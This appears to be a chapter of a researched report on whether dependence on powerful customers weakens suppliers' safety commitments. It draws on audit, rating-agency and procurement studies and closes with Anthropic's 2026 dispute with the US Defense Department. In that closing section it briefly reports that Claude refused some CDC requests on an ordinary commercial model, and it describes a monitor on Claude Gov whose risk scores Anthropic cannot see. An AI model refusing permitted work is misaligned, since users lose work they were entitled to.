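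Even a complete list of concessions couldn't show that dependence caused them. We would also need to know how less dependent companies answered the same request. Microsoft and Cisco chose safer defaults than RSA, but nobody has shown that the NSA or the Pentagon asked them for anything, which limits their value as a comparison. Juniper also had many other customers, and it reportedly agreed to such a request.

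Researchers could use NIST's records to find cases that never made the news. NIST published a list of the products it had validated with Dual_EC_DRBG, including dozens of commercial encryption toolkits. A researcher could check which toolkits used Dual_EC_DRBG by default, and whether the companies that made them relied more heavily on federal sales than the other companies on the list. This comparison wouldn't show which companies the government had pressed.

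## Do companies with large customers behave worse? The statistical evidence

Famous scandals can't show how often dependent suppliers give in to pressure. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by comparing thousands of companies with and without a large customer, including those where nothing went wrong. Most of these studies contradict the suspicion that large customers make their suppliers behave worse. In the United States, companies with large corporate customers have fewer violations on record, and companies release less toxic pollution when they have more federal contracts. But breaking the law is different from weakening a voluntary safety rule, so whether the pattern extends to voluntary rules depends on the reason for it.

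### Corporate customers and lawbreaking

Chen, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Do Major Corporate Customers Deter Supplier Misconduct?*, studied 11,005 listed US companies from 2000 to 2022. They counted a company as having a major customer if another company provided at least 10% of its revenue. They took their data on lawbreaking from Violation Tracker, a database of penalties and settlements for offences from pollution to job discrimination. Workplace safety violations were the most common.

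In an average year, about 11% of the companies had a violation on record. Companies with a major customer were 2.3 percentage points less likely to have one than other companies in the same industry, after adjusting for size, debt, profitability and other financial differences. That difference is about a fifth of the average rate.

Their penalties were also 23.4% lower, but this may largely reflect the 2.3-percentage-point drop in the share of companies with any penalty. The researchers averaged the logarithm of each company's penalties plus one dollar, which is zero for a company with no penalties and about 11.5 for one with $100,000. If $100,000 is typical, that drop alone would lower the average by 0.26, and the whole difference was 0.267. So when these companies were penalized, they may have paid about as much as other penalized companies.

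Careful companies may also find it easier to win big customers. Chen, Su and colleagues compared companies reporting a major customer for the first time with similar companies that would report one some years later. In the two years before the new customer appeared, the first group was already 3.8 points less likely to have a violation, and the gap grew by another 1.9 points afterwards. The researchers think the companies were disciplining themselves early in the hope of winning a big customer, but big customers could equally have been choosing well-behaved suppliers. Only the later change suggests that having the customer made a difference. Some of these customers also weren't new, because an existing customer first appears in the data when its share of the company's sales reaches 10%.

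### Using mergers to test for cause and effect

Economists can't assign customers to companies at random, so they look for an event that changes a company's dependence and has no other connection with its lawbreaking. They call such an event an instrument. Chen, Su and colleagues used mergers among customers. If a farm sells 8% of its milk to each of two supermarket chains and the chains merge, the farm now has a customer that buys 16%, without having done anything to attract one. If farms in this position then break fewer laws, it can't be because careful farms attract big customers. The researchers found fewer violations among suppliers whose dependence was higher because of mergers in their customers' industries.

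Their instrument is less convincing than the one in the farm example. For each supplier, they measured how much its major customers' industries had spent on mergers over five years, and weighted each industry by the share of the supplier's sales that went to those customers. But those shares are the dependence that the instrument was supposed to replace. If every industry had the same merger activity, the instrument would be the supplier's dependence multiplied by a constant, and the test would provide no evidence about cause. Merger activity does vary between industries, so the test adds some evidence, though less than a real experiment would.

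Two other results make a causal effect more believable. The difference in violations was larger for suppliers whose products closely resembled their rivals'. These suppliers' customers could easily switch, which gives the customers more power in Emerson's theory. After large penalties, companies with major customers also suffered bigger falls in profitability and sales growth than companies without them, and they tended to have fewer major customers.

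### What violation records leave out

The records include only the violations that officials found. This could distort the comparison, because companies with major customers tend to be smaller, and small companies attract less attention from regulators. Chen, Su and colleagues got similar results when they left out the largest third of companies, and slightly smaller effects when they compared companies of similar size. These checks deal with size fairly well, but not with other reasons inspectors might visit one company more than another.

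Enforcement can change quickly. Stone Update's *Slower Pace Seen in OSHA Inspections* reports that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces federal workplace safety law, carried out 21.5% fewer inspections in April to September 2025 than in the same months of 2024. It also recorded 42% fewer wilful violations. American employers are unlikely to have become that much more careful in a year, so the fall in violations probably reflects a change in enforcement.

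The type of government contract may also affect how often inspectors come. In *Unraveling the Impact of Distributed Government Authority*, Abdurakhmonov, Yu and Shi (2026) combined data on Defense Department contracts and OSHA's oversight of the companies that held them. Some contracts were fixed-price, so the supplier absorbed any extra costs, and others were cost-plus, so the government reimbursed the supplier's costs and added a profit. They conclude that fixed-price contracts lead to less discretionary oversight by OSHA, and cost-plus contracts to more. They argue that the Defense Department vets suppliers thoroughly before awarding a fixed-price contract, which reassures other agencies, while a cost-plus contract gives a supplier more room to take advantage.

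This result concerns oversight, not injuries. If it is right, two shipyards with identical hazards could have different safety records because one has a fixed-price contract and the other a cost-plus contract. A researcher who compared defence contractors' violations with those of other companies could mistake a difference in inspections for a difference in safety.

Counts of defence contractors' violations also often lack a comparison group. GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2019) examined 192 companies with some of the largest defence manufacturing and construction contracts. Together they accounted for about 46% of the Defense Department's contract spending in fiscal year 2017. Over five years, safety inspectors visited 106 of these companies and cited 83, including 52 for at least one serious violation. A violation is serious if it could well have caused death or severe injury and the employer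 knew, or should have known, of the hazard.

Large companies have many sites where inspectors might find something, so the citing of 83 of 106 companies is less damning than it sounds. GAO had no comparison group of similar companies without defence contracts, and could not tell whether the violations happened on defence work. A second GAO report, *Defense Contractors* (2020), found wilful or repeated violations of safety and labour standards at only about 1% of companies with defence contracts over five years, according to HSToday. Most of the companies in this second count were much smaller than the 192, and the report covered a narrower group of offences. Neither figure shows whether selling to the Defense Department made a company more dangerous to work for.

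### Federal contracts and toxic pollution

Chen, Su and colleagues found no clear link between having a major government customer and breaking the law. Only 5.75% of their yearly observations were of companies with such a customer, so they could easily have missed an effect. They also suggest that the government may not need to be a major customer to monitor a supplier.

Jie Chen, the first author of that study, also worked on one about federal contractors. *Government Procurement and Corporate Environmental Policies* (Chen, Jing, Keasey and colleagues, 2025) tracked toxic emissions at 793 listed US companies from 2001 to 2019. Many American plants must report these emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, so the data don't depend on inspectors catching violations, though the plants report on themselves.

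The study mainly compared each company with itself in other years. When a company had 1% more federal contracts, its toxic emissions in the following year were 0.086% lower. At that rate, doubling the number of contracts would cut emissions by about 6%. The study found no sign that companies lowered their emissions by producing less. Companies that sold more to the government were more likely to train their staff in environmental management and to invest in preventing pollution.

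The effect was stronger at companies that relied on federal contracts for more than 10% of their sales. If dependence generally made companies behave worse, we would expect the opposite. The effect was weaker, and not statistically significant, at companies that had donated to congressional candidates. Those companies may have been less worried about losing their contracts.

The researchers attribute the results to procurement rules, which direct agencies to favour less harmful products and to check whether contractors meet the environmental terms of their contracts. They also found that companies with environmental violations in the previous five years won fewer contracts. That gives companies a reason to behave well, but it also means cleaner companies may simply win more government work.

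### New committee chairs

To separate the two explanations, Chen, Jing and colleagues used changes in the chairs of five powerful Senate committees, including Appropriations and Armed Services. Earlier research had found that when a senator becomes chair of such a committee, the federal government buys more from companies in the senator's home state. A new chair usually takes over because the previous one resigns or the other party wins control of the Senate, and neither event should depend on how much a factory in the new chair's state pollutes.

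The researchers matched companies based in the new chair's state with companies of similar size in the same industry elsewhere. The two groups' emissions followed similar trends for three years before the change. Over the four years starting with the change, emissions at companies in the new chair's state fell by 29.7% relative to the other group.

This fall is suspiciously large. Based on the study's main result, a company would need about 60 times as many contracts to cut its emissions by that much, and a new committee chair is very unlikely to bring in so many. The additional contracts may have been unusually large or had unusually strict terms, or the new chair may have affected companies in other ways, for example by attracting more public attention to the state's industries. The researchers warn that the test does not fully rule out other explanations.

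The study also leaves out contracts that agencies awarded without full and open competition, on the grounds that these have fewer procedures and reporting requirements. Its results are therefore most informative about purchases where the government has other suppliers and close oversight, and provide very little evidence about an agency and a sole supplier that depend on each other, such as the Defense Department and Lockheed Martin.

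Research on other kinds of conduct also finds that federal contractors behave better. Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz, in *Government Contracting and Wage Compliance*, found that companies committed less wage theft, such as failing to pay for overtime, after they won government contracts. The improvement was greater where the government could monitor them more. *Bridging the Gap* (2025), which used data on 4 million contracts, found that government suppliers produce better financial reports than other companies, partly because of contract clauses on monitoring and certification. The government has its own reasons to check payrolls and accounts, because it could otherwise pay for work that nobody did.

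### A contrary result from China

Zhu, Yeung and Zhou (2021), in *Diversify or concentrate*, found the opposite pattern among Chinese listed companies. Those that relied more on a few large customers scored lower on corporate social responsibility, which covers what a company does for employees, communities and others beyond making money for its shareholders. The decline was greatest in how companies treated people outside their core business relationships. The study used 17,132 yearly observations from 2010 to 2019.

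Zhu, Yeung and Zhou traced the effect partly to profitability and access to finance. A large customer that has no objection to social responsibility can still reduce it by demanding lower prices or delaying payment, which leaves the supplier with less money to spend. Similarly, a company could close its safety laboratory because its biggest customer had negotiated a 15% discount, even if that customer would have liked the laboratory to stay open.

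This route to weaker safety differs from one in which a customer demands that a company drop a rule. It probably matters less for suppliers to the US government, since Cohen and Li found that companies with concentrated government sales tend to have higher profits.

Cause and effect could also run in the other direction. Bai and Astvansh (2024), in *How and Why Does a B2B Firm's CSR Disclosure Impact Its Dependence*, studied how publishing information about social responsibility affects a company's reliance on its major customers. If a good reputation brings in new customers, responsible companies will become less dependent, and dependent companies will look less responsible even if their customers haven't influenced their behavior. Zhu, Yeung and Zhou's result held up in several tests meant to address this kind of problem, including one that used an instrumental variable.

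### Do suppliers take on their customers' preferences?

These findings conflict much less if dependence leads suppliers to act on their customers' preferences than if it makes companies generally better or generally worse. Well-known brands want suppliers that won't embarrass them, and federal agencies have rules that favour suppliers with clean records. If a customer mainly wants low prices, its suppliers will cut costs, and some of what they cut may be socially useful.

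If this explanation is right, suppliers should behave differently when their customers' wishes change, even if their dependence on those customers stays the same. In 2010, 14 workers died by suicide at Foxconn's factories in China, which made products for Apple, Dell and Hewlett-Packard. After a public outcry, Apple and other companies began inspecting their suppliers' working conditions. Chen, Su and colleagues compared employee-related violations at US companies in the three years before the scandal and the three years after it began. Companies with major customers had a better record than other companies, and the gap widened after the scandal. This fits the explanation, because customers had a new reason to care how suppliers treated their workers. The evidence would be stronger if the gap in pollution violations had stayed the same, but the test didn't cover pollution.

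Huang (2025) ran a more direct test, studying what happened when government agencies increased their preference for environmentally friendly suppliers. Companies that sold to those agencies did more to prevent emissions at the source. Huang used a reform of public procurement in the European Union to test whether the purchasing rules had caused the change, and the results suggested that they had.

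Chen, Jing and colleagues also compared presidents, expecting Democratic administrations to care more about pollution. Federal contracts were associated with a larger fall in emissions under Obama than under Bush and Trump, but the difference was not statistically significant. The president's party may be a poor predictor of what a contracting officer asks for, since many procurement rules and the officials who apply them stay in place when the president changes.

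Companies also respond to what a customer might want before they have won its business. Even-Tov, She and Wang (2025), in *Combat climate change*, found that firms are likely to disclose more about their environmental policies when opportunities to sell to the government appear. This response is benign, but a company could also make concessions in anticipation of what a customer wants.

A government agency can also officially want safe contractors but fail to convey that to them. In 2019 GAO found that the Defense Department had no department-wide requirement to rate contractors on safety, although one part of the department rated its construction contractors. Officials elsewhere in the department might award a contract without knowing how many people the company had injured. An earlier GAO review found that 261 contractors facing significant proposed safety penalties had received $38 billion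 in federal contracts in fiscal year 1994, about 22% of the total GAO examined. The Center for American Progress Action, an advocacy group that wants stronger protections for contractors' workers, reported that when the Labor Department found lawbreaking on federal service contracts between 2014 and 2019, it barred companies from new contracts in 2% of cases. A contractor that sees this may reasonably conclude that its customer cares more about price and delivery than about safety.

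The main weakness of the preference explanation is that researchers have mostly tested it on customers that wanted suppliers to behave well. None of these studies identifies a group of customers that wanted a safety rule removed and then measures what their suppliers did. The Chinese study comes closest to showing a harmful effect, but nothing in it suggests that the customers wanted irresponsible suppliers. The best evidence that a customer can pass a harmful preference on to a supplier comes from individual cases, such as Juniper's reported decision to adopt a suspect random number generator because the Defense Department required it.

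The effect might also be weaker in that direction. A customer with enough power to make a supplier reduce pollution might not have enough to make it remove a safety rule. The law and most of the supplier's employees already favour reducing pollution, whereas removing a safety rule risks lawsuits, resignations and bad publicity.

### Why lawbreaking is a poor guide to voluntary limits

The claim that dependence compromises safety rests on five premises. The American studies give the most support to the second, that dependence gives a customer power over a company's decisions. They also give a reason not to assume the third, that the customer wants safety weakened, since most large customers seem to want suppliers that obey the law. But the studies don't show what a dependent company does when its customer wants a voluntary limit removed.

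Usage restrictions are the hardest case because they limit the customer. Customers have a reason to stop a supplier from poisoning a river, since they may face bad publicity and late deliveries. But when a camera maker forbids a police force to use face recognition, the police force loses something it may want and gains little in return. A customer's threat to buy elsewhere could therefore persuade the same company both to clean up its factory and to drop the restriction.

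The data would record only the first of these changes. Dropping a usage restriction is usually legal, so a company could drop all of its restrictions and still have a clean record in Violation Tracker. If the police then misused the cameras, the violation would be theirs, not the supplier's. The procurement rules that seem to explain contractors' better behaviour wouldn't do much to preserve these restrictions. They direct officials to check a contractor's pollution, payroll and accounts, but officials have no similar reason to make sure a supplier keeps restricting their own agency.

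The evidence probably applies better to safety commitments that also protect the customer. A border agency doesn't want Larkfield's drones to crash, so it has some reason to value the company's wind limit even while asking for a higher one. NASA had an even stronger reason to want safe booster motors. Such customers have mixed motives, and more dependence could make the supplier more careful or less careful, depending on which of the customer's staff it deals with.

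A researcher could adapt the committee-chair test to study voluntary limits directly, by comparing companies' published usage policies from before and after a new chair brought more federal contracts to their state. The comparison would show whether companies relaxed the restrictions that affected government more than their other restrictions. This would require hundreds of companies with written restrictions, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers, and many defence suppliers have no such restrictions or keep them in confidential contracts. There is much more evidence about auditors, who face a related problem because their job sometimes requires them to refuse the client that pays them.

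## Auditors, rating agencies and inspectors paid by those they judge

An auditor promises investors an honest opinion of a company's accounts, but the company pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. Rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, are in much the same position, as are many of the private inspectors who check factories for pollution. As professionals, they can all refuse certification, but their clients would often prefer that they didn't.

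Researchers know much more about these trades than about defence suppliers because auditors and rating agencies publish their judgments. Researchers can then check those judgments against bankruptcies, defaults or second measurements. Many companies must also disclose what they pay their auditors, which lets researchers calculate client importance, the share of an auditor's or rating agency's fees that comes from one client.

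### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest causal evidence comes from an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there that could pollute heavily have had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably skipping some measurements and inventing the figures.

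Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random. They made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report concluded.
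- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges measured a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solids in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had put 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

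Under the new system, false readings of this kind fell to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't chosen them, so the improvement can't have come only from honest firms joining the experiment.

Average pollution at plants with the new audits also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

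The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. Plants at more than ten times the limit got a closure notice or lost their electricity in over 70% of cases, compared with less than 10% for plants just over the limit. An honest report gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on it.

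### What the experiment cannot separate

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one alone. The first two changes took away the plant's power over the auditor. The other two added inspections and a reward for accuracy, which would have been possible even if plants had kept choosing their own auditors. If the inspections produced most of the effect, letting clients pay their auditors may do little harm as long as someone checks the results.

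Some evidence suggests that the last two changes mattered. Reported pollution at the experimental plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, but this comparison was not randomized. Auditors also seemed to become more accurate at ordinary plants after the colleges visited one of their clients. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, since auditors could have taken the extra money and kept inventing readings. India's 2025 national rules also provide for random assignment of auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

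The experiment also didn't test how auditors behave when one client is much more important than the others. An audit team could take on up to 15 plants a year, so a busy team might get only about 7% of its income from each. Auditors misreported anyway, because plants generally wanted good reports and a reputation for leniency attracted business. They depended on the plants as a group, much as Axon depends on the police. A cap on one client's share of an auditor's revenue would not have solved this problem.

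### Do auditors favour their most important clients?

Studies of financial auditors compare more and less important clients, and most use two measures of leniency. One is whether the auditor gives a going-concern warning, which tells investors there is substantial doubt that the company will survive another year. Companies that get this warning are more likely to change auditors. The other is the size of a company's unexplained accruals. Accruals are entries for income or costs that don't match the cash paid that year, such as an estimate of how many customers will never pay. Managers can use them to move profits between years, so a lenient auditor's clients should have larger accruals than their business can explain.

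In *Does Size Matter?*, Kenneth Reynolds and Jere Francis used going-concern warnings and accruals to study 6,747 US companies audited by the largest accounting firms in 1996. They looked at the firms' 499 local offices because no client made up even 0.2% of the sales that a whole firm audited, while the average client made up about 8% of its office's total. The offices were, if anything, stricter with larger clients. The evidence for this was fairly weak for going-concern warnings (p = 0.06) and stronger for accruals.

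The study's measure of client importance has a less obvious weakness. Reynolds and Francis had no fee data, so they used the logarithm of each client's sales. On that scale, a company with $1 billion in sales counts only twice as much as one with $1 million. The measure therefore depends much more on how many clients an office has than on whether one of them dominates it. The results held when they left out offices with fewer than three clients or at least 100, which helps, but this is still an indirect test of what an auditor does when one client provides most of the fees.

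Losing a client hurts the partner in charge of its audit more than it hurts the office, so if dependence makes auditors lenient, the effect should be easiest to detect among partners. *Client Importance and Audit Quality* found the opposite. When a client provided a larger share of a partner's audit fees, the partner was more likely to issue a going-concern warning, and the client's unexplained accruals were smaller.

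Belgian data suggest that a client's importance has no effect in either direction. Among 18,638 private companies in 2008–2010, auditors were no less likely to issue a going-concern warning to a client that was important to the firm or to the partner. Data on another 5,934 companies from 2011–2013 gave the same result. This is surprising if fear of lawsuits keeps auditors honest, because Belgian auditors had faced only about five lawsuits since 2000 and lost none in court, and the law capped their liability for a private client at €3 million.

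### Linked clients

Studies of client importance measure the combined effect of two pressures on an auditor, the fee it could lose by being strict and the lawsuits and bad publicity it could face for being lenient. Both are greater for a large client, so even if the studies find no leniency, dependence may still have had an effect that the fear of a scandal cancelled out.

Hossain, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Networked Clients' Economic Importance on Audit Quality*, found a way to partly separate an auditor's risk of losing fees from the risk of being sued. In Australia, the same person sometimes sits on the audit committees of several companies that use the same audit partner. If the partner falls out with one company, that committee member may recommend that the others drop the partner too, so being strict with one company could lose the partner several fees. But if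 the partner is lenient and that company collapses, the other companies won't necessarily sue. The links therefore increase the potential cost of being strict more than the potential cost of being lenient.

Partners who relied more on fees from the linked companies were less likely to give a company its first going-concern warning, and the company's unexplained accruals were larger. The results were similar when Hossain and colleagues compared companies that were equally likely to have such links. Companies with well-connected committee members may still differ in ways the data don't capture. But this is the best evidence in the audit literature that dependence itself weakens an auditor's judgment, and it may help explain why studies of single clients so often miss the effect.

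### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, roughly half of it for work other than the audit. This was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so by the usual measure the firm hardly depended on Enron. But Enron was the Houston office's biggest client. The scandal destroyed the whole firm, so Andersen as a whole had strong reason to be strict.

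Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which set up a public board to inspect auditors and increased their legal exposure. *Three Essays in Audit Quality* (Zhang, 2011) compared audits in 2000–2001 with audits in 2004–2007. Before the Act, auditors outside the four largest firms let clients report larger unexplained accruals when those clients provided more of an office's fees. This link was mostly due to the smallest auditors, and it disappeared after the Act. The four largest firms showed no such link in either period, perhaps because they already had a lot to lose from a lawsuit.

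The later sample was more than five times as large as the earlier one, so Zhang would probably have detected the link if it had continued at the same strength. What ended it is less clear, because Andersen's collapse frightened auditors at about the same time as the law changed. Many large companies also changed auditors in these years, and the bigger audit firms outside the top four gained most, so the later clients may have differed from the earlier ones. The result fits the idea that liability and inspection protect an auditor's judgment, but a comparison of two periods can't prove it.

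Zhang found no link between fees and going-concern warnings, even before the Act. This makes the Belgian result less reassuring, because it rests on those warnings alone. Failing to warn investors about a company that soon goes bankrupt is an obvious and serious mistake, so an auditor under pressure may first give way on something less obvious and less serious, such as a slightly generous estimate of unpaid bills. Similarly, a supplier might keep its most famous safety rule but interpret the smaller ones more generously for its biggest customer.

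### Rating agencies

Investors paid for credit ratings until the 1970s. Today the companies and banks that issue the debt pay the three big agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, and an agency usually earns its full fee only if it publishes the rating. An issuer that expects a poor rating from one agency can hire another.

Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured debt ratings*, tested whether rating agencies favoured issuers that brought them more work. They studied 672 deals, mostly European, in which a bank bundled mortgages or other loans and sold investors slices of the bundle. For each deal, they converted the ratings into the extra interest investors usually demanded for debt with those ratings. They also measured how much work rating such deals the issuer gave each agency in the six months before and after the deal.

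Efing and Hau found that agencies gave better ratings to the issuers that brought them more business. They compared how different agencies treated the same issuer. Bank of America, for example, gave S&P 76% more of this business than it gave Fitch. If S&P rated the bank's deals more favorably than Fitch did, the bank's own quality can't explain the difference. They estimated that about four times as much business was associated with ratings that implied 0.04 percentage points less interest, compared with an average of 0.10 points.

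The effect was larger for complicated deals, which outsiders find harder to check, and in the boom years of 2004–2006, when few borrowers were defaulting and a generous rating was unlikely to be exposed soon. Both patterns make sense if agencies weigh the fee against the chance of being caught. But issuers may also have sent more deals to agencies that already rated them generously, which would produce much of the same pattern even if no agency had changed a rating to please a client.

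Clients could also have influenced ratings through the managers of client relationships. Efing and Hau quote a US Justice Department lawsuit against S&P, which describes a 2004 memo giving these managers a role in discussing the criteria for ratings. If the managers helped to loosen the criteria, an analyst could apply them honestly and still produce a rating that was too high.

Other comparisons point the same way. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. According to Treasury & Risk's *Big spenders rank higher* (2011), a study of 30 years of Moody's ratings found that no A-rated country had defaulted, compared with 1.8% of A-rated corporate bonds and 27.2% of A-rated securities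 backed by mortgages and other loans. Countries and cities paid about half as much for their ratings as issuers of riskier debt. But much of the 27.2% probably comes from a single housing crash, which the agencies may just have failed to predict.

Rating fees may also understate what an issuer is worth to an agency. Moody's earned $2.3 billion from ratings in 2015 and another $1.2 billion from other services, according to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*.

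Rating agencies say they depend on investors' trust. Efing and Hau give two reasons why this may not restrain them. Many investors don't have the time or skill to notice an inflated rating. Others may welcome one, because regulations often let a bank or insurer hold less capital against highly rated debt. Concern for reputation keeps auditors, rating agencies and inspectors honest only if the people who rely on their judgments can recognise bad ones and don't want them.

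### Applying this to a government customer

The Gujarat experiment and the Sarbanes-Oxley evidence suggest that outside inspection makes the most difference, though neither isolates its effect. Liability probably helps, but the Belgian data make it hard to believe that fear of lawsuits is the only reason auditors behave well. Concern for reputation seems to have made large American accounting firms stricter with big clients, but in Gujarat auditors benefited from a reputation for leniency.

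A government customer can weaken all three. An auditor who approves false accounts may face lawsuits from investors, and the client can't stop them. But in the United States, a company that builds military equipment to a government-approved design can often avoid liability for defects in that design if it warned the government about the dangers it knew of. The supplier then has a good reason to report a danger but little reason to refuse the order. After the Challenger disaster, Thiokol negotiated its main penalty with NASA, its own customer. When a supplier drops a usage restriction, the people the restriction protected may also be unable to sue, because they live abroad or never learn that an agency used the product on them.

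The colleges in Gujarat could contradict an auditor because they didn't work for the plant. But if a defence ministry buys a product, tests it and classifies the results, nobody outside the ministry can check whether the supplier's safeguards still work. GAO did, however, report on safety problems at Thiokol's plant, and a court or legislature can also examine what an agency has bought. These bodies can provide a similar check on a supplier, as long as they have access and the agency doesn't control their budget or findings.

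Clients also have a reason to value an auditor's independence, since a clean opinion is worth little if investors think the auditor would approve anything. An agency that wants a usage restriction removed gains nothing from the supplier's reputation for refusing. The supplier can also agree without lying, usually by signing a new contract, whereas an auditor who gives way signs a false statement and risks losing the right to practise. Both differences suggest that suppliers will give way more readily than auditors, so the reassuring studies of large accounting firms probably don't apply to them.

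The Australian audit partners with linked clients may be the closest match to a supplier with a powerful government customer. If an agency can damage a supplier's sales to other buyers, the supplier risks losing much more than its contract with the agency when it refuses the agency's demands. But the supplier's liability for giving in stays the same, and the agency may be able to reduce it.

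## Anthropic and the US military, 2024 to 2026

In February 2026 the US Defense Department told Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, to remove its safety restrictions or lose its business with the government and with every company that worked for the military. Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use but would not drop the last two, and the government carried out much of the threat.

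Two lawsuits made the dispute public. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California gives the fullest account in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She had the negotiators' emails and a description, undisputed by the government, of their most important meeting. She ruled for Anthropic, so her inferences about officials' motives are more open to question than the facts both sides accepted.

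### The relationship before the dispute

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. One of its agencies gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

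Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave its commercial customers. By January 2026 its usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude might select a target and launch a weapon without a human decision.

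The department didn't treat these terms as a security problem at the time. The government's lawyers later cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

### Limits a supplier cannot observe

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two prohibitions. On its commercial models, it runs safeguards that can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the prompts, so its own systems would not have revealed it if the department had used Claude for mass surveillance. Anthropic also can't change a model or switch it off after delivering it to the military.

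A restriction may do some good even if the supplier can't check whether it is followed. Officials who know about it may ask a lawyer before going ahead, and if someone leaks a violation, the supplier can sue. But the restriction offers little protection against a small group in a classified programme that decides to ignore it.

Anthropic could also ask customers how they were using Claude, but doing so proved risky. An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post, cites press reports that the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to that use. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating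 with Amodei, nevertheless cited the question as a reason to distrust the company.

Anthropic could instead have trained Claude Gov to refuse the two uses. The department tests each model before deploying it, so both sides would have known about the refusals. But a model given only one step of a task may not have enough information to identify the task's purpose. If someone asks it to label vehicles in a photograph, the labels could go to a human analyst or straight to a weapon.

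### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic that it must first remove every usage restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude for all lawful purposes.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this a general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services. The order appeared in a subsection whose title included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". After this, Michael could not let Anthropic keep a restriction without making an exception to the department's rule.

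Amodei argued that legal limits on surveillance were not enough, because AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address". He also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude was not yet reliable enough to use where a mistake could kill people.

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract terms from December 4 to March 4. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but refused to drop two of them. Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

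The department denied that it wanted to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, who said that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement. If so, the restrictions would have constrained the department little in practice, and its main objection was to a supplier setting them. Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the two limits. A military commander would understandably dislike that arrangement, but it also shows that Anthropic was prepared to consider exceptions to one of the limits it later refused to remove.

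### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He did not suggest that Claude was insecure. At the end of the meeting he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause.

He said that if Anthropic refused, he would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other federal agency. Alternatively, he said, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

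The department's threat to exclude Claude implied that it was too dangerous to use, while the threat to compel its supply implied that it was too important to do without. The threats were still consistent as bargaining tactics, since exclusion would make it expensive for Anthropic to refuse and the department could use compulsion to override a refusal.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He acknowledged that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

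### The penalties and their reach

On February 27, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Defense Department and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced on social media that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. On its face, this would have barred those companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

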